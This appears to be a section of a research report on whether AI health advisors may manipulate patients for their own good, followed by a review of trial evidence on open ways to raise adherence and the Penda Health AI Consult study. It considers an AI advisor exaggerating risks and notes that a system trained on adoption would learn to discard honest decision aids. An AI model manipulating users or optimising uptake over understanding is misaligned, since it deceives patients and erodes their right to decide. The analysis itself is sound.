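Whether influence still works once a person knows about it is a separate question from whether the person still accepts it. A patient who learns why a clinic chose a default might keep the appointment out of inertia and still resent the tactic. Trials of disclosed nudges, which the next section covers, can show whether a nudge still works without settling whether people accept it.

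Some manipulation easily passes the test of openness. The doctor who says he will be upset has disclosed his method. Sunstein imagines a cinema that warns its audience about subliminal advertisements in its previews. The audience would know about the influence but could do little to resist it. He concludes that openness is necessary in most cases but isn't sufficient.

Some honest influence fails the test. A teenager who does the opposite of whatever his parents want may reject a good reason once he learns that they hope it will persuade him. People can also agree in advance to influence that works only if nobody announces it. Sunstein gives the example of an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him quit. His consent is unusually clear. A patient's general wish to be healthy is much weaker evidence of consent, so an AI advisor should ask rather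 than infer it.

The result also depends on how the advisor describes itself. An advisor that exaggerates every risk may truthfully say "I want to help you stay healthy," so it has to disclose its method as well as its goal. A trained system may not be able to describe its method accurately, because training can reinforce a phrase that works without recording why it works. Developers would need to test the system from outside, for instance by explaining its methods to users and seeing how they react.

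Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they want from a system, and afterwards whether they approve of how it changed them. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because the system may have changed the standards people use to judge it.

### The case for benevolent manipulation

Suppose 1,000 people at high risk of stroke have turned down a drug that would prevent a stroke in 30 of them. An honest explanation persuades 200 to take it, while a frightening exaggeration persuades 600. If the people persuaded are typical of the group, the honest explanation prevents 6 strokes and the exaggeration prevents 18. An advisor that refuses to exaggerate has to explain why it should be honest even though 12 more people will have strokes.

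The patients' refusals may not reflect their considered values, either. One may have heard an alarming story from a cousin, and another may be putting off the decision. An advisor that avoids every non-rational influence leaves such patients to the influences already acting on them, some of which come from people with something to sell. Sunstein makes this point about cigarettes. Advertisers had long associated smoking with happy, attractive people, so a government that responded with frightening pictures could claim it was countering one emotional appeal with another.

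Some philosophers also doubt that manipulation takes away as much autonomy as its critics say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Sarah Buss's argument that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that manipulation is a common and often harmless part of life, including courtship. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that only empirical testing can show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

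Sunstein imagines a manipulator who cares only about people's welfare, knows everything he needs to know and never makes a mistake. Sunstein says that if only welfare matters, people should celebrate such a manipulator, although any distress they feel on learning they were manipulated would count against him.

Doctors who mislead patients for their own good, a practice called therapeutic deception, have long been a milder version of this figure. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein recalls his mother telling his father that tests had found nothing serious, when his father had an untreatable brain tumour and about a year to live. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong. Her lie may have spared his father months of dread, but it also kept him from deciding how to spend the time he had left. She wasn't trying to get him to follow any advice, though. A doctor who manipulates a patient to reduce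 a serious health risk is closer to the present problem, and Sunstein thinks that might be good.

The best-known dispute in public health is over graphic warnings on cigarette packets. The US Food and Drug Administration tried to require them, and a trial court objected that the pictures aimed to provoke an emotional response instead of conveying plain facts. In 2012 an appeals court also ruled against the agency, finding that it had too little evidence to justify the requirement. Sunstein suggests that such warnings might be defended on the grounds that they could save many lives that plain facts would not, or that they could correct smokers' underestimates of the danger.

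Only the first of these is a defence of manipulation. If smokers underestimate the danger and a picture raises their fear to match it, Noggle would call the picture honest, however unpleasant it is. Much of what people call benevolent manipulation may be honest in this way. The difficult cases are those in which only a distorted sense of the danger would persuade people.

### When the advisor is wrong

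Sunstein's main welfare objection to manipulation comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that outsiders usually know less about a person's life than that person does. An advisor may know more than a patient about drugs but less about her circumstances, tastes and values. Manipulation is also a warning sign, since an advisor with good reasons could usually just give them. There are exceptions, such as when time is short or the patient can't reason about the choice.

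How much the advisor's mistakes matter depends partly on how well people can spot them. Suppose an advisor is right 95% of the time. After an honest explanation, patients follow 60% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, because some of the wrong ones look wrong to them. Manipulation makes them follow 90% of both. Per 100 recommendations, manipulation gets patients to follow 28.5 more right ones and 3.5 more wrong ones than honest explanation does. It does more good than harm unless following wrong advice is more than about 8 times as harmful as missing right advice. For an advisor that is right 99% of the time, the threshold is about 42 times.

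The figures are invented, but they suggest that this objection weakens as AI systems improve. It doesn't disappear, partly because refusals can reveal mistakes. In the warehouse study described earlier, workers overrode an algorithm that failed to account for items that fold. If the algorithm had manipulated them into obeying, its designers would have been less likely to discover the problem. Manipulation would make a 95% success rate harder to verify, and harder to maintain when circumstances change.

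### The recipient's right to decide

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it serves goals they chose, because it damages their decision-making. A person secretly steered into exercising and eating well is healthier, but no longer understands why he acts as he does. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. Sunstein (2025) argues similarly in *Evaluating Manipulation*, on Kantian grounds, that manipulation denies people agency and insults their dignity.

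Few philosophers think this right is absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and a man who manipulates a friend out of going back to an abusive partner after she had decided for herself to leave. Both acts seem justified, but in the second case an honest method would still seem better if one had been available. Philosophers call such an act "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that something real counts against it even when other considerations outweigh it.

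Susser and colleagues agree that saving someone in immediate danger could outweigh the harm, but they expect such cases to be rare. An AI system that advises people about blood pressure is seldom in that position, because it can usually explain again later. The example of the 1,000 patients also assumes that the only choices are one honest explanation and one exaggeration. Simpler dosing or a cheaper drug might persuade some of the 800 who remained unconvinced. If every open method failed, respecting people's decisions would still mean accepting the 12 strokes, and defenders of the right to decide should admit that.

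### The loss of trust

Manipulation can also make people less likely to follow good advice later. Suppose an exaggeration raises the chance that a patient follows one recommendation from 60% to 80%. If she finds out, she follows only 30% of the advisor's next ten recommendations, instead of 60%. On average, she follows 0.2 more recommendations because of the exaggeration, but 3 fewer if she discovers it. If all the recommendations matter equally, the exaggeration does more harm than good when the chance of discovery is above about 7% (0.2 ÷ 3).

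The damage can spread to other advisors. Everyone knows, as Sunstein notes, that a car advertisement is trying to sell cars, and can discount its claims. Patients have less reason to discount what a doctor says. A medical advisor that uses an advertiser's methods exploits trust that more honest advisors have earned. If patients become suspicious, the honest advisors will lose influence too.

This objection depends on people finding out, which they may never do if the exaggerations make them healthier.

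### If the advisor is reliably right

If an AI advisor almost never makes a medical mistake, the objection that it might be wrong loses most of its force, but only when its advice also fits what the patient wants.

People's right to decide for themselves counts against manipulating them even when the advisor is right. But respecting that right then has a greater downside, because people lose a benefit each time they refuse the advice.

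The objection about trust still partly holds. People who discover that an advisor has manipulated them have little reason to believe it did so only when it was right. An advisor with an excellent record also has less need to manipulate, because it can show people the record. As long as people can check and refuse its advice, they can also notice if it stops being reliable.

### Rules about harm and rules about method

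A rule can forbid manipulation for its outcomes or for its methods, but only a rule about methods clearly covers manipulation that benefits the person. Akbulut and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act, as they describe it, prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when the practices cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 may therefore not cover an AI advisor that frightens a patient into taking a drug that helps her.

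The answer is less clear for a system with many users. Suppose a system exaggerates risks when advising a million people. Most of them benefit, but one in a thousand suffers serious harm from a drug they would otherwise have refused. Any one patient is unlikely to be seriously harmed, but some patients almost certainly will be, about 1,000 in all. A regulator who considers each conversation separately could reach a different conclusion from one who considers the whole system.

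Akbulut and colleagues think that developers should evaluate a model's methods of influence as well as its effects. Before release, a developer can observe how a model tries to influence people, but can't ethically expose volunteers to significant harm to test whether the model causes it. Their study therefore counted manipulative tactics as well as changes in belief and behaviour. Google DeepMind had already published some of the results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. Akbulut and colleagues add that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in their public documents. Such a document rules out benevolent manipulation only if it prohibits the methods themselves, not just their harmful use.

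Rules about method are hard to write because they must define the method. Sunstein thinks that manipulation takes too many forms for a general ban, which is one reason the law seldom targets it directly. Requiring proof of intent is also difficult. Carroll and colleagues note that the offence of market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, and that courts have few precedents for intent in algorithms. They also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that courts often ask how a reasonable person would understand an advertisement. That question is much harder to answer when a system writes each message for one person at one moment.

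A developer could avoid some of these problems by prohibiting specific acts instead of manipulation in general. The rules could forbid an advisor to invent evidence, leave out a known risk because it might discourage the patient, or hide what it is trying to get her to do. Auditors could check for each act without deciding which philosopher is right, and the rules would apply even when the advice was correct.

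## Which open strategies raise adoption of recommendations

An advisor that follows rules like these can still raise adherence in many ways. Health services have used these methods for decades, mostly in the open, and researchers have tested the main ones in hundreds of randomised trials. They typically raise adherence by a few percentage points.

Much of the evidence comes from Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of health research. Its *Audit and feedback*, updated in 2026, is by far the largest of the reviews used here. The oldest, Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients*, covers trials up to March 2007. Cochrane also published *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* in 2019 and a review of printed material by Giguère and colleagues in 2020. *Tailored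 interventions to address determinants of practice* covers programmes that choose their methods to suit local obstacles. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials of on-screen prompts, with about 1.2 million patients.

| Strategy | How it works | Studies | Gain in recommended practice, in percentage points | Certainty | Can the recipient see it? |
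|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed material | Clinicians receive a guideline or summary | 84 | 4 (1 to 9) | Moderate | Yes |
| Educational visits | A trained visitor discusses the practice in person | 69 | 5.6 (3.0 to 9.0) | No rating | Yes |
| Local opinion leaders | A respected colleague promotes the practice | 24 | 10.8 (3.5 to 14.6) | Moderate | Mostly, but colleagues may not know that a programme recruited the leader |
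| Audit and feedback | Clinicians see how their own practice compares with a standard or with peers | 292 | Median 2.7 (0.0 to 8.6), weighted mean 6.2 | Moderate | Yes |
| Reminders and decision support | Software shows a recommendation during care | 108 | Mean 5.8 | No rating; results varied widely | Yes, though not always the rule behind it |
| Tailored strategies | Organisers identify local obstacles and choose remedies to match | 79 | About 7, from a starting rate of 50% | Moderate when compared with untailored strategies | Depends on the remedy |

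The brackets contain the middle half of the results. The figure for tailored strategies is converted from an odds ratio of 1.34 compared with no strategy, which would raise adoption of a practice from 50% to about 57%.

The figures in the table do not reliably rank the strategies. Opinion leaders have the highest figure, but many of their trials added other methods, and only 18 of the 24 studies measured compliance. The reviews also calculate their averages differently. Comparisons across trials can mislead, as the trials of tailoring show. Tailored strategies had an odds ratio of 1.49 against untailored ones and 1.34 against no intervention. If untailored strategies do any good, the second ratio should be higher than the first, so the two groups of trials probably differed in more than their comparison groups.

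### Audit and feedback

Audit and feedback relies on clinicians wanting to improve once they learn that they are falling short. A Cochrane review found 292 randomised studies of it up to June 2020. Physicians received the feedback in about four out of five, and nearly half targeted prescribing. The reviewers estimated the effect from 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback and together reported 558 measures of how often clinicians did what they should.

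The median gain from feedback across those 558 measures was 2.7 percentage points, which on its own makes feedback look barely worthwhile. The weighted mean was more than twice as large, at 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), so the apparent benefit depends heavily on which figure is quoted.

One reason for the difference is that the size of the biggest gains affects a mean but not a median. If five practices improve by 0, 1, 3, 6 and 20 points, the median is 3 and the mean is 6. The real results look similarly lopsided. The lower quartile (0.0) was 2.7 points below the median, and the upper quartile (8.6) was 5.9 points above it.

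The other reason is weighting. The median counts every measure once, so a trial that tracked 20 practices has 20 times the influence of a trial that tracked one, and a tiny trial's result counts as much as a huge trial's. The mean allows for several measures coming from the same trial, and gives more weight to trials with a larger effective sample size. This is smaller than the number of patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to receive similar care. If each doctor has m patients, and ρ measures how alike their care is, then

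effective sample size = number of patients ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 patients shared equally among 20 doctors and ρ = 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 3.45, or about 290.

A hospital that gives feedback on a single practice should probably expect an improvement closer to 3 points than 6. A health system that runs many such programmes might average more, because a few large successes would raise the mean. Both figures may be somewhat too high, since the reviewers judged 39% of the studies to have a high risk of bias.

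Earlier Cochrane reviews reported higher medians. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* (2014) gives 7 points for the 2003 review, and the 2012 review found 4.3. The latest median counts every outcome separately and the earlier ones did not, so the decline may not mean that feedback has become less effective. Ivers and Foy report that effects have, if anything, grown slightly over the past decade. They also describe a reanalysis which found that the estimate had settled by 2003, after 30 trials. Researchers then ran many more trials of whether feedback works, when they could have been testing how to improve it.

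### What makes feedback work better

Cochrane compared trials of feedback to clinicians that had a given feature with trials that lacked it. Effects were larger when clinicians saw their own figures rather than their team's, when a colleague they already knew championed the feedback, and when they could discuss it instead of just reading it. Action plans and help with using the data were also associated with larger effects.

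Feedback also worked better when it compared clinicians with top performers or a benchmark, but comparing them with the average of all their peers made no significant difference. This may be because the average reassures everyone above it, including doctors who still have a lot to improve.

Feedback also improved practice more where it was worse to begin with. Across all the trials the odds ratio was 1.47, which would raise adherence to a recommended practice from 50% to about 60%, but from 90% to only 93%.

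Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. The theory behind the method predicts the opposite, because a doctor can easily put one report aside but will find it harder to ignore a series that shows the same shortfall. Perhaps researchers plan repeated feedback for the most stubborn problems, or perhaps clinicians read the first report and skip the sixth. Repetition was not assigned at random across the trials, so the finding does not show that a hospital would do better to stop after one report. In a French trial, teams in 20 surgical departments received quarterly charts of their own results, and major complications fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the comparison hospitals.

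A trial in eight rural Kenyan hospitals, described by Ivers and Foy, provides some support for discussing feedback in person. The hospitals received either written feedback with basic training or face-to-face feedback with fuller training and a local facilitator. After 18 months, hospitals with the fuller programme prescribed adequate fluids for 67.2% of children with severe dehydration, compared with 40.6% at the others. Because the programmes also differed in training and facilitation, it is unclear how much the conversations contributed.

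Feedback mainly changes what clinicians control themselves. In 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, a programme of quarterly reports, visits and computer searches reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%. It had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which also depend on the patient. A later version, aimed at opioid prescribing, reached 316 practices and led to about 15,000 fewer patients receiving opioids, so even a modest effect can matter across a whole region.

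Clinicians who reject feedback tend to say that their patients are different, that the data are poor, or that they don't know how to do better. An action plan helps only with the last problem. The first two objections are sometimes correct, because routine records often leave out the facts that would justify a doctor's decision.

### Antibiotics for colds

Most doctors know that antibiotics do not cure colds, so antibiotic prescriptions for colds are a good test of methods that do more than inform. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) enrolled 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All the clinicians first received education on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned the practices to receive none, one, two or all three of the following methods for 18 months.

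- Suggested alternatives: the record system offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- Written justification: the system asked clinicians who ordered an antibiotic to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record showed that they had given no justification.
- Peer comparison: a regular email told clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", meaning those with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing, and showed the others how far behind they were.

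The table shows the percentage of visits for colds, acute bronchitis and flu that ended in an inappropriate antibiotic prescription.

| | Start | Month 18 | Extra change compared with control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

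Written justification and peer comparison clearly worked. The evidence for suggested alternatives was weaker, and combining methods produced no detectable bonus or penalty.

The control practices improved by 11 points, and none of the methods added that much further improvement. Education, a long-term decline in prescribing, and the knowledge that researchers were watching may all have contributed. Without a control group, peer comparison would have appeared to cut prescribing by 16 points, about three times its estimated effect.

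An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested the same three methods and had the same problem. Prescribing for these illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole group, but none of the methods had a significant effect. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 2.29. The pilot was therefore too small to rule out even a halving of the odds, so it doesn't contradict the larger trial.

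### What lasted

The researchers then followed the practices for a year after the methods stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the results. They come from a separate analysis, so the starting figures differ slightly from those at month 18.

| | When the methods stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
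| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Only peer comparison was still significantly better than control. Its lead had shrunk from 9.4 points to 5.5, partly because the control practices kept improving. The lead for written justification had shrunk from 8.1 points to 1.6.

The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts disappeared, whereas the peer comparison emails had never been part of the visit. They also suggest that the emails made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves. The trial doesn't directly support either explanation. If the second explanation is right, the emails changed what doctors wanted to do, while the justification box mostly made the wrong choice more awkward while it was there.

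The effects of peer feedback don't always last this well. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports on 29 practices where antibiotic prescribing fell from 35.2% to 23.0% of visits during a programme of education and peer feedback. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, prescribing rose to 28.9%, so about half of the improvement remained. This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. CIDRAP mentions an earlier trial of feedback in which prescribing returned to its original level.

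Asking doctors to explain their prescribing can have much larger effects where prescribing is very high. At 25 rural Chinese hospitals, one programme reviewed prescriptions at monthly meetings and asked the top 10% of antibiotic prescribers to explain why they had not followed the guidelines. It also trained doctors and educated parents. As Ivers and Foy recount, antibiotic prescribing for children's colds and similar infections fell from 82% to 40% in six months, while it fell from 75% to 70% at the comparison hospitals.

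### Prompts, visits and respected colleagues

On-screen prompts raise the share of patients who receive recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In Kwan and colleagues' review, 39.4% of patients in the typical control group received this care, so a typical prompt would raise the share to about 45%, and more than half of patients would still not receive it.

Two design features were associated with larger gains. Systems that required a reason for refusing did 4.8 points better than others, and systems that let the clinician carry out the recommendation on the same screen did 4.4 points better. Acting on the same screen saves effort, while requiring a reason makes refusing harder, even for a doctor who is right to refuse. A doctor who has to justify overriding a false allergy warning five times a day may start to obey it. Requiring a reason therefore suits recommendations that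 are nearly always right, such as not giving antibiotics for a cold.

The results varied widely. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. Smaller trials reported larger gains, which may mean that small trials with disappointing results went unpublished. Only 17 of the 122 trials considered alert fatigue.

Improvements in recorded care also had little effect on patients' health. In the 30 trials that measured outcomes such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points.

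Educational visits are modeled on the visits that drug company sales representatives have long made to doctors. The visitor in these trials usually worked for a university or health service and had nothing to sell. A Cochrane review found that the visits had small but consistent effects on prescribing, with a median improvement of 4.8 percentage points, and less predictable effects on other kinds of care. In eight trials that compared visits with another method, usually audit and feedback, visits worked slightly better.

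Researchers usually find opinion leaders by asking clinicians to name people whose advice they value. When opinion leaders were the only method used and the comparison group received nothing, the median gain in adoption was about 9 percentage points, and the middle half of results ranged from a slight loss to a 15-point gain. Cochrane could not determine which of their teaching methods worked best, because most trials barely described what the leaders did. There is also too little evidence to tell whether patients benefited.

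An opinion leader recommends a practice openly but may not disclose having been recruited to do so. A surgeon who hears a colleague praise a new guideline over lunch will take it as an independent opinion, and would probably give it less weight on learning that a programme had recruited the colleague. Organisers can prevent this misunderstanding by announcing who the leaders are and what they have agreed to do.

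### Changing the setting

All of these methods rely on clinicians to change their behaviour. Another approach is to make the recommended action easier, or to make it happen unless someone objects.

Defaults can have very large effects when people have no strong preference. Patel and colleagues (2016) studied what happened when the University of Pennsylvania's health system made generic drugs the default on its prescribing screen, with a box to tick for anyone who wanted the brand. Generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. The study had no randomised control group, but the jump came immediately after the change. Doctors had little reason to resist, since the generic contains the same active ingredient and costs less.

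Defaults have less influence when doctors have a view of their own. Montoy and colleagues (2020) randomly varied the preset number of opioid tablets on prescriptions in two emergency departments. Each extra preset tablet added about 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, so lowering the preset from 15 to 5 would reduce the average by roughly two tablets.

Defaults can also sway decisions that have no correct answer. Halpern and colleagues (2013) gave 132 seriously ill patients a form for stating their wishes about end-of-life care. When the form had comfort-oriented care already selected, 77% chose it, compared with 61% when nothing was selected and 43% when life-extending care was. A hospital could use such a default to shift the share of patients choosing comfort care by more than 30 percentage points. Because the decision is so personal, this default is much harder to defend than one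 for generic drugs.

### Checklists

Checklists remind people of steps they already agree with, and some checklist programmes have reported dramatic results. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) studied a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. But besides using a checklist, hospitals put the supplies together on one cart, let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step, and regularly showed staff their own infection rates.

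Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Many health systems then adopted the checklist, and Ontario effectively required its hospitals to use it.

Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced the checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

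The Ontario hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but a team can tick every box without having the conversations the checklist calls for. The eight hospitals in the original study had volunteered and had help introducing the checklist, whereas many in Ontario used it because they were required to. Surgery in Ontario was also safer to start with, so there was less to gain. The original before-and-after study may also have overestimated the benefit. However, a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, by Haugen and colleagues (2015), found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% with the checklist.

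Outcomes may not improve even when people follow more recommendations. The BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh, India (Semrau and colleagues, 2017), combined a childbirth checklist with coaching for birth attendants. Two months into the programme, attendants completed 72.8% of the recommended practices, compared with 41.7% in the control facilities. This 31-point gain is among the largest in this field, but the rates of death and serious complications were almost the same in both groups, at 15.1% and 15.3%. Attendants may still have missed the practices that mattered most, or the facilities may have lacked the skills and equipment to treat the problems they found.

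### Removing cost and effort

When cost keeps people from following advice, the open remedy is to lower it, but this may help less than expected. Choudhry and colleagues (2011) studied 5,855 insured Americans who had recently had a heart attack and made preventive drugs free for a randomly chosen group. Adherence rose by only 4 to 6 percentage points, from a starting range of 36% to 49%. Price was evidently not the main reason most patients missed their drugs.

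Simplifying the treatment raised adherence more in the UMPIRE trial (Thom and colleagues, 2013), which tested a single pill combining several heart drugs. After about 15 months, 86% of people given the combined pill reported taking their treatment regularly, compared with 65% of those on usual care. The effect on their health was modest, with systolic blood pressure only 2.6 points lower than in the usual-care group.

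A trial outside medicine separated the effect of giving people information from the effect of reducing the work they had to do. Bettinger and colleagues (2012) worked with a tax preparation company whose staff helped low-income families fill in the long federal form for student aid. Among high school seniors in these families, 36% completed two years of college, compared with 28% of the control group. Other families received an estimate of the aid they could get but no help with the form, and their children did no better than the control group.

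### How large nudge effects are

Academic papers have often reported large effects for nudges such as defaults, simplified letters and peer comparisons. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared such papers with the complete records of two nudge units that work with American governments. The units had run 126 trials covering 23 million people.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
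|---|---|---|
| Average effect, in percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 2 points, and a small trial measures this with a standard error of 2.25 points. The result will be statistically significant only if the estimate is above about 4.4 points. Around one such trial in seven will exceed that by luck, and their estimates will average about 5.6 points. If journals publish only these trials, readers will believe the nudge is almost three times as effective as it is. A very large trial would measure the 2 points accurately and still be statistically significant, so selection would barely distort its result.

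Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudge used. The units mainly changed letters and emails and rarely had the chance to change a default, so their average is a good guide to the effect of improving a letter but not of changing a default.

Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would have made the desired choice anyway, this is a gain of roughly 17 percentage points. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data, correcting for publication bias, and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, or less than 2 points, with an interval that reached down to zero.

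Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished, and nobody can check those assumptions directly. The nudge units' complete records don't have this problem and also point to a small positive effect. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that effects vary a lot, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero. Their evidence on changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, was inconclusive. An average across everything researchers call a nudge may not be very informative, since it mixes reworded emails with automatic enrolment.

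### Nudges that people know about

Trials so far suggest that a default keeps most of its effect when people are told about it. This matters because an honest advisor could not use nudges that worked only while people were unaware of them.

Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical form about end-of-life care with some options already selected. Some participants learned about the default beforehand, while others learned about it afterwards and could then change their answers. The default still influenced both groups. In a study with real money by Bruns and colleagues (2018), a preset contribution to climate protection increased what people gave, and telling them about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not noticeably weaken the effect. In a Dutch field experiment by Kroese and colleagues (2016), snack shops at railway stations moved healthier food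 next to the till, and sales of it rose whether or not a sign explained why.

People may accept a disclosed default without approving of it. Steffel and colleagues (2016) found that disclosing a default did little to reduce its effect, but asking people to spell out their preferences between the options did reduce it. So at least some people who accepted a disclosed default would have chosen differently if they had thought about it more. A clinic that wants patients to decide for themselves could explain its default and ask them a question or two about what they want.

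Most of these studies involved small stakes or hypothetical decisions, and nearly all tested defaults. They provide little evidence about whether a frightening story would still work after the advisor explained why it chose that story. Peer comparison and written justification don't need this test, because the clinicians in Meeker and colleagues' study could see both throughout.

### When informed people decline

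Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options and the likelihood of each outcome, with questions to help people work out what matters to them. Most are not designed to persuade, but they are about as close as medicine gets to purely rational persuasion.

In a Cochrane review of 209 trials (Stacey et al., 2024), people who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options and were more likely to make choices that fitted their values. The effect on uptake depended on the decision. In the 2017 version, people who used the aids were less likely to choose major elective surgery or a screening test for prostate cancer, and more likely to start new diabetes drugs.

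Informing people can also lower uptake of something health authorities want them to accept. Smith and colleagues (2010) sent Australian adults with little formal education a decision aid about bowel cancer screening, and sent a control group standard information.

| | Decision aid | Standard information |
|---|---|---|
| Made an informed choice | 34% | 12% |
| Completed the screening test | 59% | 75% |

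People counted as informed if they understood the main facts and acted in line with their attitude to screening. The decision aid nearly tripled the share who were informed, and reduced screening by 16 points. Hersch and colleagues (2015) found similar effects when they told Australian women that breast screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. More women made an informed choice (24% versus 15%), and fewer intended to be screened (74% versus 87%).

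Screening prevents some deaths from bowel cancer, so a few of the people who declined the test may die as a result. But although uptake was higher with the standard information, 88% of the people who received it did not make an informed choice. Some of them would probably have declined if they had understood the test better.

A programme judged only on adoption would drop the decision aid and keep the standard information. An AI system trained on adoption would learn to do the same, even if it never lied. To avoid this, its developers would also have to measure whether people understood the options and whether their decisions matched what they said they wanted. A patient who understood the test and declined it would then count as a success.

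## Raising the use of AI advice without manipulation

Penda Health, the network of Nairobi clinics that developed AI Consult, has used several of these open methods to get clinicians to act on AI advice. The first version, launched in February 2024, gave feedback from a language model only when a clinical officer clicked a button in the patient's record and chose what to ask about. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and rated 85 of the responses better than neutral and none harmful. But *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct, useful feedback.

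Another evaluation, *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, found even lower use. Clinicians consulted the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, although use rose from 4% to 47% over that time, so the 60% may describe a later period. The evaluation also notes that overconfident clinicians don't ask for advice. Advice given only on request therefore doesn't reach them when they are wrong without suspecting it.

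In January 2025, Penda replaced this version with the one described earlier, which checks notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians could ignore a yellow signal, but a red one appeared as a pop-up that they had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could still leave their decision unchanged.

Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For those without it, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579, probably because two digits were swapped.

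In the first month, the tool seemed to change little. About 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups, even though one group couldn't see the alerts. In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others in using it. Managers told each clinician what share of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert and which tenth of their peers they fell in. Many clinicians were surprised by their ranking. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

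Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group.

To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The table shows how much less often errors occurred with the tool (95% intervals in brackets).

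| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. Judging by the published figures, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49% in the later period. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. Among the patients Penda reached eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

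### How much the coaching contributed

Korom and colleagues present the larger effect after February as evidence for active deployment. Penda assigned the tool at random, so the study gives good evidence that the tool and everything that came with it reduced errors in the records. But Penda did not randomly assign the coaching and rankings; every clinician with the tool went through the same two periods in the same order, and other things changed between the two periods.

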